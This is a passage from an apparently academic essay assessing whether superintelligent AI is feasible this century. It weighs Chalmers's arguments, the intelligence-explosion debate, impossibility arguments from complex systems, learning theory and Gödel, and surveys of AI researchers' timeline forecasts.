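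Chalmers's second argument for AI is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to the history of flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two ways to use this precedent. One is to simulate evolution on a computer. They estimate that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, with perhaps 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, and they raise the total from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> neurons to include other animals. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution and finish within one year, a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations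 per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so closing even the smallest gap, a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, would have taken about a century.

Programmers trying to produce intelligence by simulating evolution could skip much of the original process. A great deal of natural selection shaped other traits, such as immune systems, and it often worked against intelligence because brains use energy and take time to mature. But Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether these shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, and they doubt that such a simulation will become practical soon.

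The other way is to treat evolution as a sign that the problem isn't extremely hard. This inference is subject to what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, or that it takes so much luck that only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces it. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Concluding from our own existence that intelligence evolves easily looks like interviewing only lottery winners and concluding that the lottery is easy to win.

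Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. According to the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. There are vastly more such observers if intelligence evolves easily, so people should be nearly certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who reasons this way should risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on easy evolution, even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable. Many people will find it suspicious that a principle can settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The principle also implies that anyone who gives some probability to a world with infinitely many observers like them should be certain that they live in one.

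The self-sampling assumption gives the argument from evolution less support. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the finding is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Other facts about evolution can still be evidence, as long as they did not have to be true for people to exist.

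The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, but a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved on a planet without clever octopuses or crows, so the fact that such abilities evolved several times is evidence that they are not wildly improbable for animals that already have simple nervous systems.

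This evidence is incomplete. Nervous systems of the kind these animals share evolved only once, perhaps by a fluke. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last step to that level might have been a fluke too, although Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to get there may prevent others from following. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never be scaled up.

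The timing of evolution on Earth gives some information about its last stage. Suppose that intelligence requires several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where all of them occur in time, they tend to be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of more than five billion, which suggests only a handful of hard steps. The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. However, a single step in that period could still have been arbitrarily improbable.

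Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption. They add that a problem evolution could solve without great luck might still be very hard for engineers, so any confidence that engineers can solve it has to come from elsewhere. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evolutionary argument. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the self-indication assumption, responded by giving evolution a secondary role and relying mainly on emulation. That seems right, because evolution is useful evidence against some particular obstacles but doesn't show how many remain.

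### Room above the human level

Matching people is not enough for superintelligence, so there must also be something above the human level to reach. The usual argument for this compares brains with computers. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, gives these figures:

| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating frequency | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second | About 2 billion cycles per second, roughly ten million times as fast |
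| Signal speed | Some hundreds of metres per second | 300 million metres per second for light, roughly a million times as fast |
| Size | Has to fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | As much as its owner can supply |

Computers also don't get tired, and people can copy and edit a computer's contents far more easily than a brain's. AI Impacts adds that brains had to evolve to use little energy and to fit in a head small enough for birth, and that engineers don't face these limits.

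The first row does not mean that computers could think ten million times as fast as people. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, which all work at once. The very simple neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom mention need about 1,000 operations per neuron to simulate one second. A processor that did one operation per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second would therefore need about 14 hours to simulate one second of brain activity. With a more realistic model, which needs 1.2 million operations per neuron, it would need nearly two years. Engineers can make up the difference by using many processors in parallel, but the simulation's speed will then depend on their budget and on how much detail they can leave out.

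Chalmers does not count a mere gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. A mouse that thought a million times as fast would probably still not learn algebra. Greater size or power isn't enough either, since whales have much bigger brains than people. But speed can increase how much an already intelligent system achieves. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did during five years of the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than human ones.

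People already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. They can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and AI Impacts observes that nobody could get much better at choosing lunch from a menu. But there was room for improvement at Go, and there probably is in science and engineering. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence, which evolved quite recently, were the highest possible. The comparison with computers makes this even harder to believe, because many of the brain's limits come from being made of cells and having to fit in a skull. Systems much better than people at many tasks are therefore very likely to be physically possible, though the figures don't show how to design one.

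### Methods that can be extended

Chalmers's argument for moving from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Nearly every computer program has room for improvement, so writing a program by hand is probably extendible. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are too, since people can improve the learning or evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer.

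Biological reproduction, the standard way to make human-level intelligence, does not seem to be an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers writes that better sex does not mean that "our babies will be geniuses". Brain emulation has the same problem, because once a copy behaves like the original brain, making the copy more exact will not make it more intelligent.

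This is awkward for Chalmers, since emulation is his main reason to expect AI at all. He answers that emulations would help researchers find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and use them to learn how thinking works. This is plausible, because they could try thousands of changes on an emulated brain and undo those that went badly. But finding an extendible method relies on future discoveries in a way that copying a brain does not.

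Several critics doubted that machines would get far beyond people. The AI researcher Drew McDermott allowed that AI+ might exist but saw little reason to think AI++ possible, and said that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that one method was unlikely to lead all the way to AI++, but replied that getting from AI to AI+ takes only a small extension. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that designing something more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation and machine learning could both succeed without it. The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class, and so can never create AI++. But if people compute no more than ordinary computers can, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same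 class, and Chalmers sees no reason why AI++ should not belong to it too.

### The intelligence explosion

Chalmers supports the step from AI+ to AI++ with Good's argument that each machine could design a better one. The argument's crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

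Suppose that AI++ requires 100 times the intelligence of its human designers, on some suitable scale, and that each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. The 49th generation will exceed that level, because 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the machines will never be more than about 21% above their starting level.

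Chalmers recalls that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley applied Good's reasoning to teaching. If somebody trained a superteacher who was better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, including training teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. Defenders of Good's argument have to explain why designing AI is different from training teachers.

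Chalmers's main evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average human designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this evidence far too weak. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. It is also not obvious that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, which suggests that a person can be highly intelligent without being equally good at design.

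Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to spend far more. Thorstad doubts that AI researchers could escape this, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

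Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If engineers can speed up only the processes that take 90% of an algorithm's running time, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Performance also often rises much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on the usual measures.

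How much diminishing returns matter depends on how quickly they set in. Bostrom, as Thorstad explains, models the growth of intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If machines do the designing, optimization power might rise in proportion to their intelligence. How fast their intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance.

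| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Rate of change is proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*<sup>2</sup> | Intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time, on paper |
| Stays the same | *I* | It doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | A constant | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Rises as *I*<sup>2</sup> | 1/*I* | It rises more and more slowly, but without a ceiling |

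Bostrom used the case in the first row to describe an intelligence explosion, partly because he assumed computing had improved at a steady rate with roughly constant effort. Thorstad's figures for chip research are strong evidence against that assumption. They do not rule out the cases in the lower rows, which all eventually pass any given level unless physical limits stop them first.

Thorstad argues against a sudden and sustained intelligence explosion, which the feasibility premise does not require. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. That is slow for an explosion but fast enough to happen by 2100. With growth of 10% a year, the same increase would take a little over 70 years,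 and with 2% almost 350. Diminishing returns could therefore determine whether superintelligence is feasible this century, even though they don't show that it is impossible.

Good's defenders can also reply that falling productivity matters less if the supply of researchers grows fast enough. Transistor counts kept doubling even as each improvement became harder, because companies put more people and money into the work. Machines that could do research could be copied in large numbers, given enough hardware to run them. Chalmers similarly says that speed and numbers could produce something close to AI++ even if the algorithms hardly improved. Whether growth in the number of researchers outweighs falling productivity is partly an empirical question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider how much AI speeds up AI research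 to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

An intelligence explosion might also improve only a narrow set of abilities. Chalmers shows that the argument works without any general notion of intelligence, if machines can use some ability, such as programming, to create successors with more of it. But better programmers are not necessarily better scientists or negotiators, and he regards the strength of such connections as an open question. Superintelligence has to be superior in virtually all domains, so an explosion in one ability would produce it only if many of these connections hold.

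### Centuries or this century

Chalmers chose "within centuries" partly to make his premises easier to accept. When critics said that human-level AI was far off or that the brain was very complex, he could answer that centuries should be enough. Someone who defends the feasibility premise cannot give this answer, because that premise has a deadline of about 2100. All of Chalmers's premises could be true even if nobody now alive will see AI++.

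In 2010 he put his credence that human-level AI would exist before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", although he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he put little weight on forecasts based on faster hardware.

This estimate covers only the first of his three premises. If AI arrives in 2090, and AI+ and AI++ each take another 20 years, superintelligence will not arrive until 2130. But the estimate already allows for wars, bans and a lack of interest, because it is for what will exist rather than what people will be able to build. His credence that human-level AI will be feasible by 2100 should therefore be somewhat higher. He gave no figure for superintelligence by that date.

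## Arguments that it is impossible

Some people confidently call superintelligent agents impossible this century, although the LessWrong author claimed that nobody can. They think that even human-level AI is impossible. If they are right, so is superintelligence, because a machine that greatly exceeded the best people at nearly everything would also have reached human level. Their arguments differ in how much they would rule out. An argument against all machines would rule out superintelligent agents entirely, but one against digital computers would still allow other devices, and one against learning from data would still allow other ways of making a program.

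### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have developed the most elaborate of these arguments. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called this perhaps the strongest case yet made against AGI. Landgrebe and Smith restate the argument and reply to objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

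Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no computer, however fast, can reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. They hold that explicit equations can capture what they call logic systems, but not complex systems, such as the weather or the stock market. In a review of their book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven marks of a complex system. Its elements and boundaries change over time, different kinds of element interact in different ways, and all four basic physical forces are usually at work. A supply of energy keeps it away from equilibrium, its relation to its surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences in its state can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith think that a human being is such a system, and that human intelligence depends on the whole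 of it.

A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if two averages agree:

average along one history, over a long enough time = average across all possible histories

A process is non-ergodic if the average along one history never settles on a value, or settles on a different one in more than a negligible share of histories. What an observer sees then depends on where the process started and what has happened since.

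Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps playing will win about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. They therefore lose about 5% a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,150.

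In machine learning, engineers adjust a model until it makes few errors on its training examples, then test it on examples they held back. Low error on the test is good evidence of low error later only if the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never produce such a distribution, because they are non-ergodic. However much data engineers collect, the system will meet situations in use that the data did not represent, so good test results do not guarantee good performance later. Since nobody can write down the equations of a complex system either, they conclude that an adequate model of human intelligence is impossible.

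One objection rests on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network should be able to approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems prove that a suitable network exists but do not show that training will find it. They add that real situations do not stay within a fixed range, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. This seems a fair account of the theorems, which address doubts about what networks can represent but give little reason to expect that training will succeed.

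A deeper objection comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, a claim now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He meant a quantum computer, since ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly in his strict sense. A brain is a finite physical system, so it should be possible to simulate one.

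Landgrebe and Smith are materialists about the mind. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the brain's equations and starting state, which nobody can obtain for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the environment they exchange energy and information with. They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment.

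The reply about particles matters only if a simulation has to follow every particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument requires just enough detail to reproduce behaviour approximately. The reply about trajectories is compatible with human-level AI, because one trajectory of a brain is one person thinking. A simulation of that trajectory would be human-level AI even though, like the person, it could not predict the stock market.

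### Whether a machine needs the model

A machine may not have to model people to exceed them. Rapaport (2024), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that emulating the brain is one way to reach the goal of AI, not the goal itself. People also differ in intelligence, so a human-level machine only has to fall within the human range. Simon compares the brain to a hurricane. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AI would have to be intelligent but would not have to replicate a particular person.

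AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without a model of any human player. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess is a logic system with fixed rules, and that general intelligence has to cope with a world full of complex systems. That reply would make their argument about modelling the brain's surroundings rather than the brain itself.

But people may not cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Simon doubts that individuals really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and thinks that computer models, though imperfect, are arguably the best tools for dealing with hurricanes. A machine can use these models too if they are enough for coping. If they aren't, people don't cope either, and a machine can match people without coping.

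Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But a person's experience is also a limited sample of the past that guarantees nothing about the future. People cope without an adequate mathematical model, so such a model can't be necessary for coping. To keep their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a computer needs the model when a brain does not. They say that a computer can only run models, but a program does not have to be a model of its surroundings. It can be a procedure for trying things, detecting errors and correcting them, as a coding agent does when it runs its tests and reads the error messages.

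The step from non-ergodic processes to changing distributions also has a gap, because a non-ergodic process can still be easy to predict. Suppose a machine picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then flips that coin forever. The average across many such machines is 50% heads, but no single machine ever settles at 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anybody who watches the first 20 flips can predict the rest quite well. The gamble with wealth is just as easy to learn, because the multipliers and their probabilities never change. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack such recurrent patterns. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much regularity the world contains, which the definition of ergodicity does not settle.

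A model can also perform well without a guarantee that it will. Suppose a model errs in 2% of the cases that its training data represent, and that 5% of the cases it meets in use are of some new kind. Even if it gets every new case wrong, it will err in only about 7% of cases overall, although the distribution of cases in use differs from that of the training data, as Landgrebe and Smith say it always will.

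Succeeding at 93% of steps may not be enough for an agent, because one that could not repair its mistakes would complete a 50-step task only about 3% of the time. The disagreement is about how often new situations arise, how badly a system handles them, and whether it can recover. These are empirical questions, and the answers may well change as the systems do.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AGI is impossible because it would have to emulate human dialogue, which nobody can model and so no program can implement a model of. Programs now converse on almost any subject, although nobody has an adequate mathematical model of dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith say in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that these programs know nothing and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. That may be true, but the definition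 of an agent doesn't require it to understand its plans as a person would.

In 2026 they also predict that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with data that systems have not trained on and that developers cannot optimise for, the results will show that machines cannot cope with sequences missing from their training material. They criticise several existing benchmarks at length, including a widely used set of programming problems, but concede that a flawed benchmark is not evidence that systems lack the ability it was meant to measure.

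The word "impossible" may be too strong here. Rapaport observes that the book often says only that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves open that somebody will invent mathematics that can. He also notes that the complex-systems experts whom Landgrebe and Smith cite call such systems algorithmic and deny that they are incomprehensible. The 2026 paper addresses future mathematics in its last paragraph, where Landgrebe and Smith offer a forecast: they "do not think" the human mind is capable of creating what would be needed. Simon is sceptical of this forecast because engineers often find a good enough approximation when they want one badly. For instance, the motion of three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, but NASA has still sent spacecraft to asteroids.

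If the argument were sound as it stands, it would rule out both superintelligence and emulated brains on any digital computer, in this century or any other. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but their reasons are about computers that run models, so the argument would not rule out every machine. Simon mentions neural organoids, programmable assemblies of living nerve cells that surely have whatever complexity nerve cells provide. He also thinks that digital systems can be complex in the required sense. Training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, since different runs can get stuck in different places.

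The argument holds up best as a narrower claim that a system trained once on fixed data, then left to work unattended in a changing world, may fail in ways its tests did not reveal. This is a good reason to distrust that route to superintelligence, but systems that keep learning take a different one.

### The difficulty of learning from human behaviour

Some problems are out of reach because the work of solving them grows too fast as the input gets larger. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. If the time instead doubles with each added bit, a method that takes one second for 20 bits will take about 38 million billion years for 100 bits. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more bit in the same time, so a century of better hardware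 would make little difference.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they are willing to grant that thinking is a form of computation. They object to the step from "possible in principle" to "feasible in practice", and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

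Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it, and the samples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Some program short enough to fit in the available memory is sure to do the job, and the task is to find a program *A* such that

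probability that *A* does something a person might do ≥ chance + *ε*(*n*)

*n* is the number of bits in the description of a situation, and *ε*(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them in any situation. A random guess is then right 25% of the time, and if descriptions are 100 bits long, a score of 26% could be enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success is not negligible.

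The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it.

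Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give the method the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produced on fresh strings. If the program did better than chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise there would almost certainly be none. Running this procedure several times would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia has no fast learning method.

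Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", a system that resembles a human mind in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that dividing the work does not help, because if engineers could quickly model each human ability and quickly combine the models, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the proof rules out.

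Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof is not about human behaviour. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including one in which a cryptographic function scrambles the labels, so the proof needs Ingenia's method to work for every such distribution. But an engineer who wants human-like AI needs a method that works for just one distribution, that of human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and most of their sentences are roughly grammatical.

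To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although computers learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

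Guerzhoy gives an analogy from logic. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-hard in general but easy when no clause contains more than two variables, so showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining that formula. Similarly, a learning method can succeed on structured data because of its inductive bias, a tendency, present before training, to learn some patterns rather than others. For instance, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed in a way that suited natural images. No one has proved that there is no suitable bias for human-like AI, though it may never be found.

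A defender of the proof might say that some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. No learner could predict the messages without the key, but neither could another person, so failing to predict them doesn't show that a machine is less than human-like. Repairing the proof would require identifying some unlearnable behaviour that matters and defining "human-like" precisely enough to use in a proof. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

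His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The low bar that van Rooij and colleagues set for Ingenia is also a problem. If their theorem applied to real human behaviour in the way they suggest, no practical program could choose human-like behaviour even slightly more often than chance. But a phone that suggests the next word of a message does far better than picking words at random. They could reply that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows with *n*, so success at any particular size doesn't refute it. That is true, but then the theorem alone doesn't rule out success at the size of the situations people face, either.

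Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from samples of behaviour, not to digital computers in general. A brain scan would provide information about how the brain works that no list of behaviours contains. Training a system by trial and error, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, rewards results instead of resemblance to people. The proof would rule out one route to superintelligence, though today's language models do start by learning from samples of behaviour.

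### Gödel's theorem

A much older argument relies on mathematical logic. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems. For any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove this sentence". Suppose *F* is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict *G*, making *F* inconsistent. So *F* cannot prove *G*, which is what *G* states, and *G* is therefore true.

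Lucas imagined somebody claiming that a certain computer can do whatever a human mathematician can. The theorems this computer can produce are those of some formal system *F*. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning sees that the Gödel sentence of *F*, called *G*, is true, but the computer can never prove it. The same argument applies to any other computer, so Lucas concluded that no computer is equivalent to the mathematician.

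The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the mathematician has proved only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that as well. To assert *G* without the "if", the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. People may know that a short list of axioms is consistent, but a program that matched a human mind might be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would ever contradict itself. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction in it.

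Penrose answered that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that the methods they agree on are sound. Even if this is true, those methods could be equivalent to a program too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. Mathematicians would then be computers that could not identify their own program, which Gödel's theorem allows.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that they are all more intelligent than Lucas.

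This argument applies to digital computers, or more exactly to anything whose output a formal system could generate. If it worked, it would show that people always beat such machines at one intellectual activity. That might rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine, but not Bostrom's superintelligence. Penrose thinks the gap is much wider, because he traces understanding in general to quantum processes in the brain. Even then, as Chalmers noted, the argument would not rule out devices built to use those processes.

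### Whether "more intelligent" means anything

Some people object that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, so engineers have nothing to build. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues replied with *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody dated 1 April that pretends to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They ask whether "human-level largeness" means height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many measures, they conclude that any machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They say that lamp posts exceed human size only "in narrow dimensions", while people have "universal largeness" because they can stand on chairs or put on thick sweaters. They also argue that a machine together with a human will always be larger than the machine alone.

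Things can still be compared without a single scale. An ocean liner is larger than a person by height, volume or weight, and Carlsmith's mansion is similarly preferable to a shack. The definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either, because it compares a system with the best humans one domain at a time.

The parody is effective against a bad form of argument, but it does not show that intelligence is like size. Garfinkel and colleagues also include a mock argument that is closer to the one from complex systems. It holds that nobody will ever make anything larger than an adult human, because scientists don't fully understand how a fertilised egg grows into one. Shipbuilders didn't need that understanding, because there was an easier way to make large things. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that there may be no easier way to make something that copes with an open world.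 That depends on what engineers can get machines to do, which neither the parody nor the definition of intelligence can settle.

In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues explain why they set out to prove that supersized machines are impossible and not just unlikely to arrive soon. They say that many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that none is likely soon, but still think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events. The objection about meaning applies to all machines, and to any other being that people might call more intelligent than themselves. It can't lower anyone's credence in superintelligence, because it doesn't rule out any machine that anyone might build. If engineers built a system that outperformed every living scientist, general and negotiator, people could dispute only what to call it.

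## Forecasts of when it will be possible

The feasibility premise is about this century, but none of the arguments so far includes a date. Forecasters estimate dates by surveying AI researchers, pooling the estimates of practised forecasters, or modelling what AI would need and when people could supply it. Almost all of these dates are for human-level AI of some kind, so applying them to superintelligent agents requires a further step.

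### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, asking nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the one from 2016. AI Impacts asked respondents when HLMI (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it, and told them to assume that no major disruption would hold science back. Like the feasibility premise, the question is about what people will be able to build.

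The surveys also included questions about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Answers (HLMI / full automation) | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 respondents in all | 2042 | 2098 |

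The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecast time until an even chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024.

These years come from an average of all the respondents' forecasts, not from the median respondent's answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three out of ten respondents thought HLMI would never be feasible, the average could not rise above 70%, however soon the others expected it. Adamczewski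 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. About half of the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The last date was therefore usually 2073, and any probability for 2100 depends on how the curve continues after that. The other half gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Both groups were asked for the same information, but the fixed-date group put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the other group put it 17 years away.

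The gap between HLMI and full automation is much larger, with researchers in 2023 putting full automation 69 years later. Yet it should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The answers about tasks imply that human-level AI will probably be feasible long before 2100, while the answers about jobs imply that it probably won't be.

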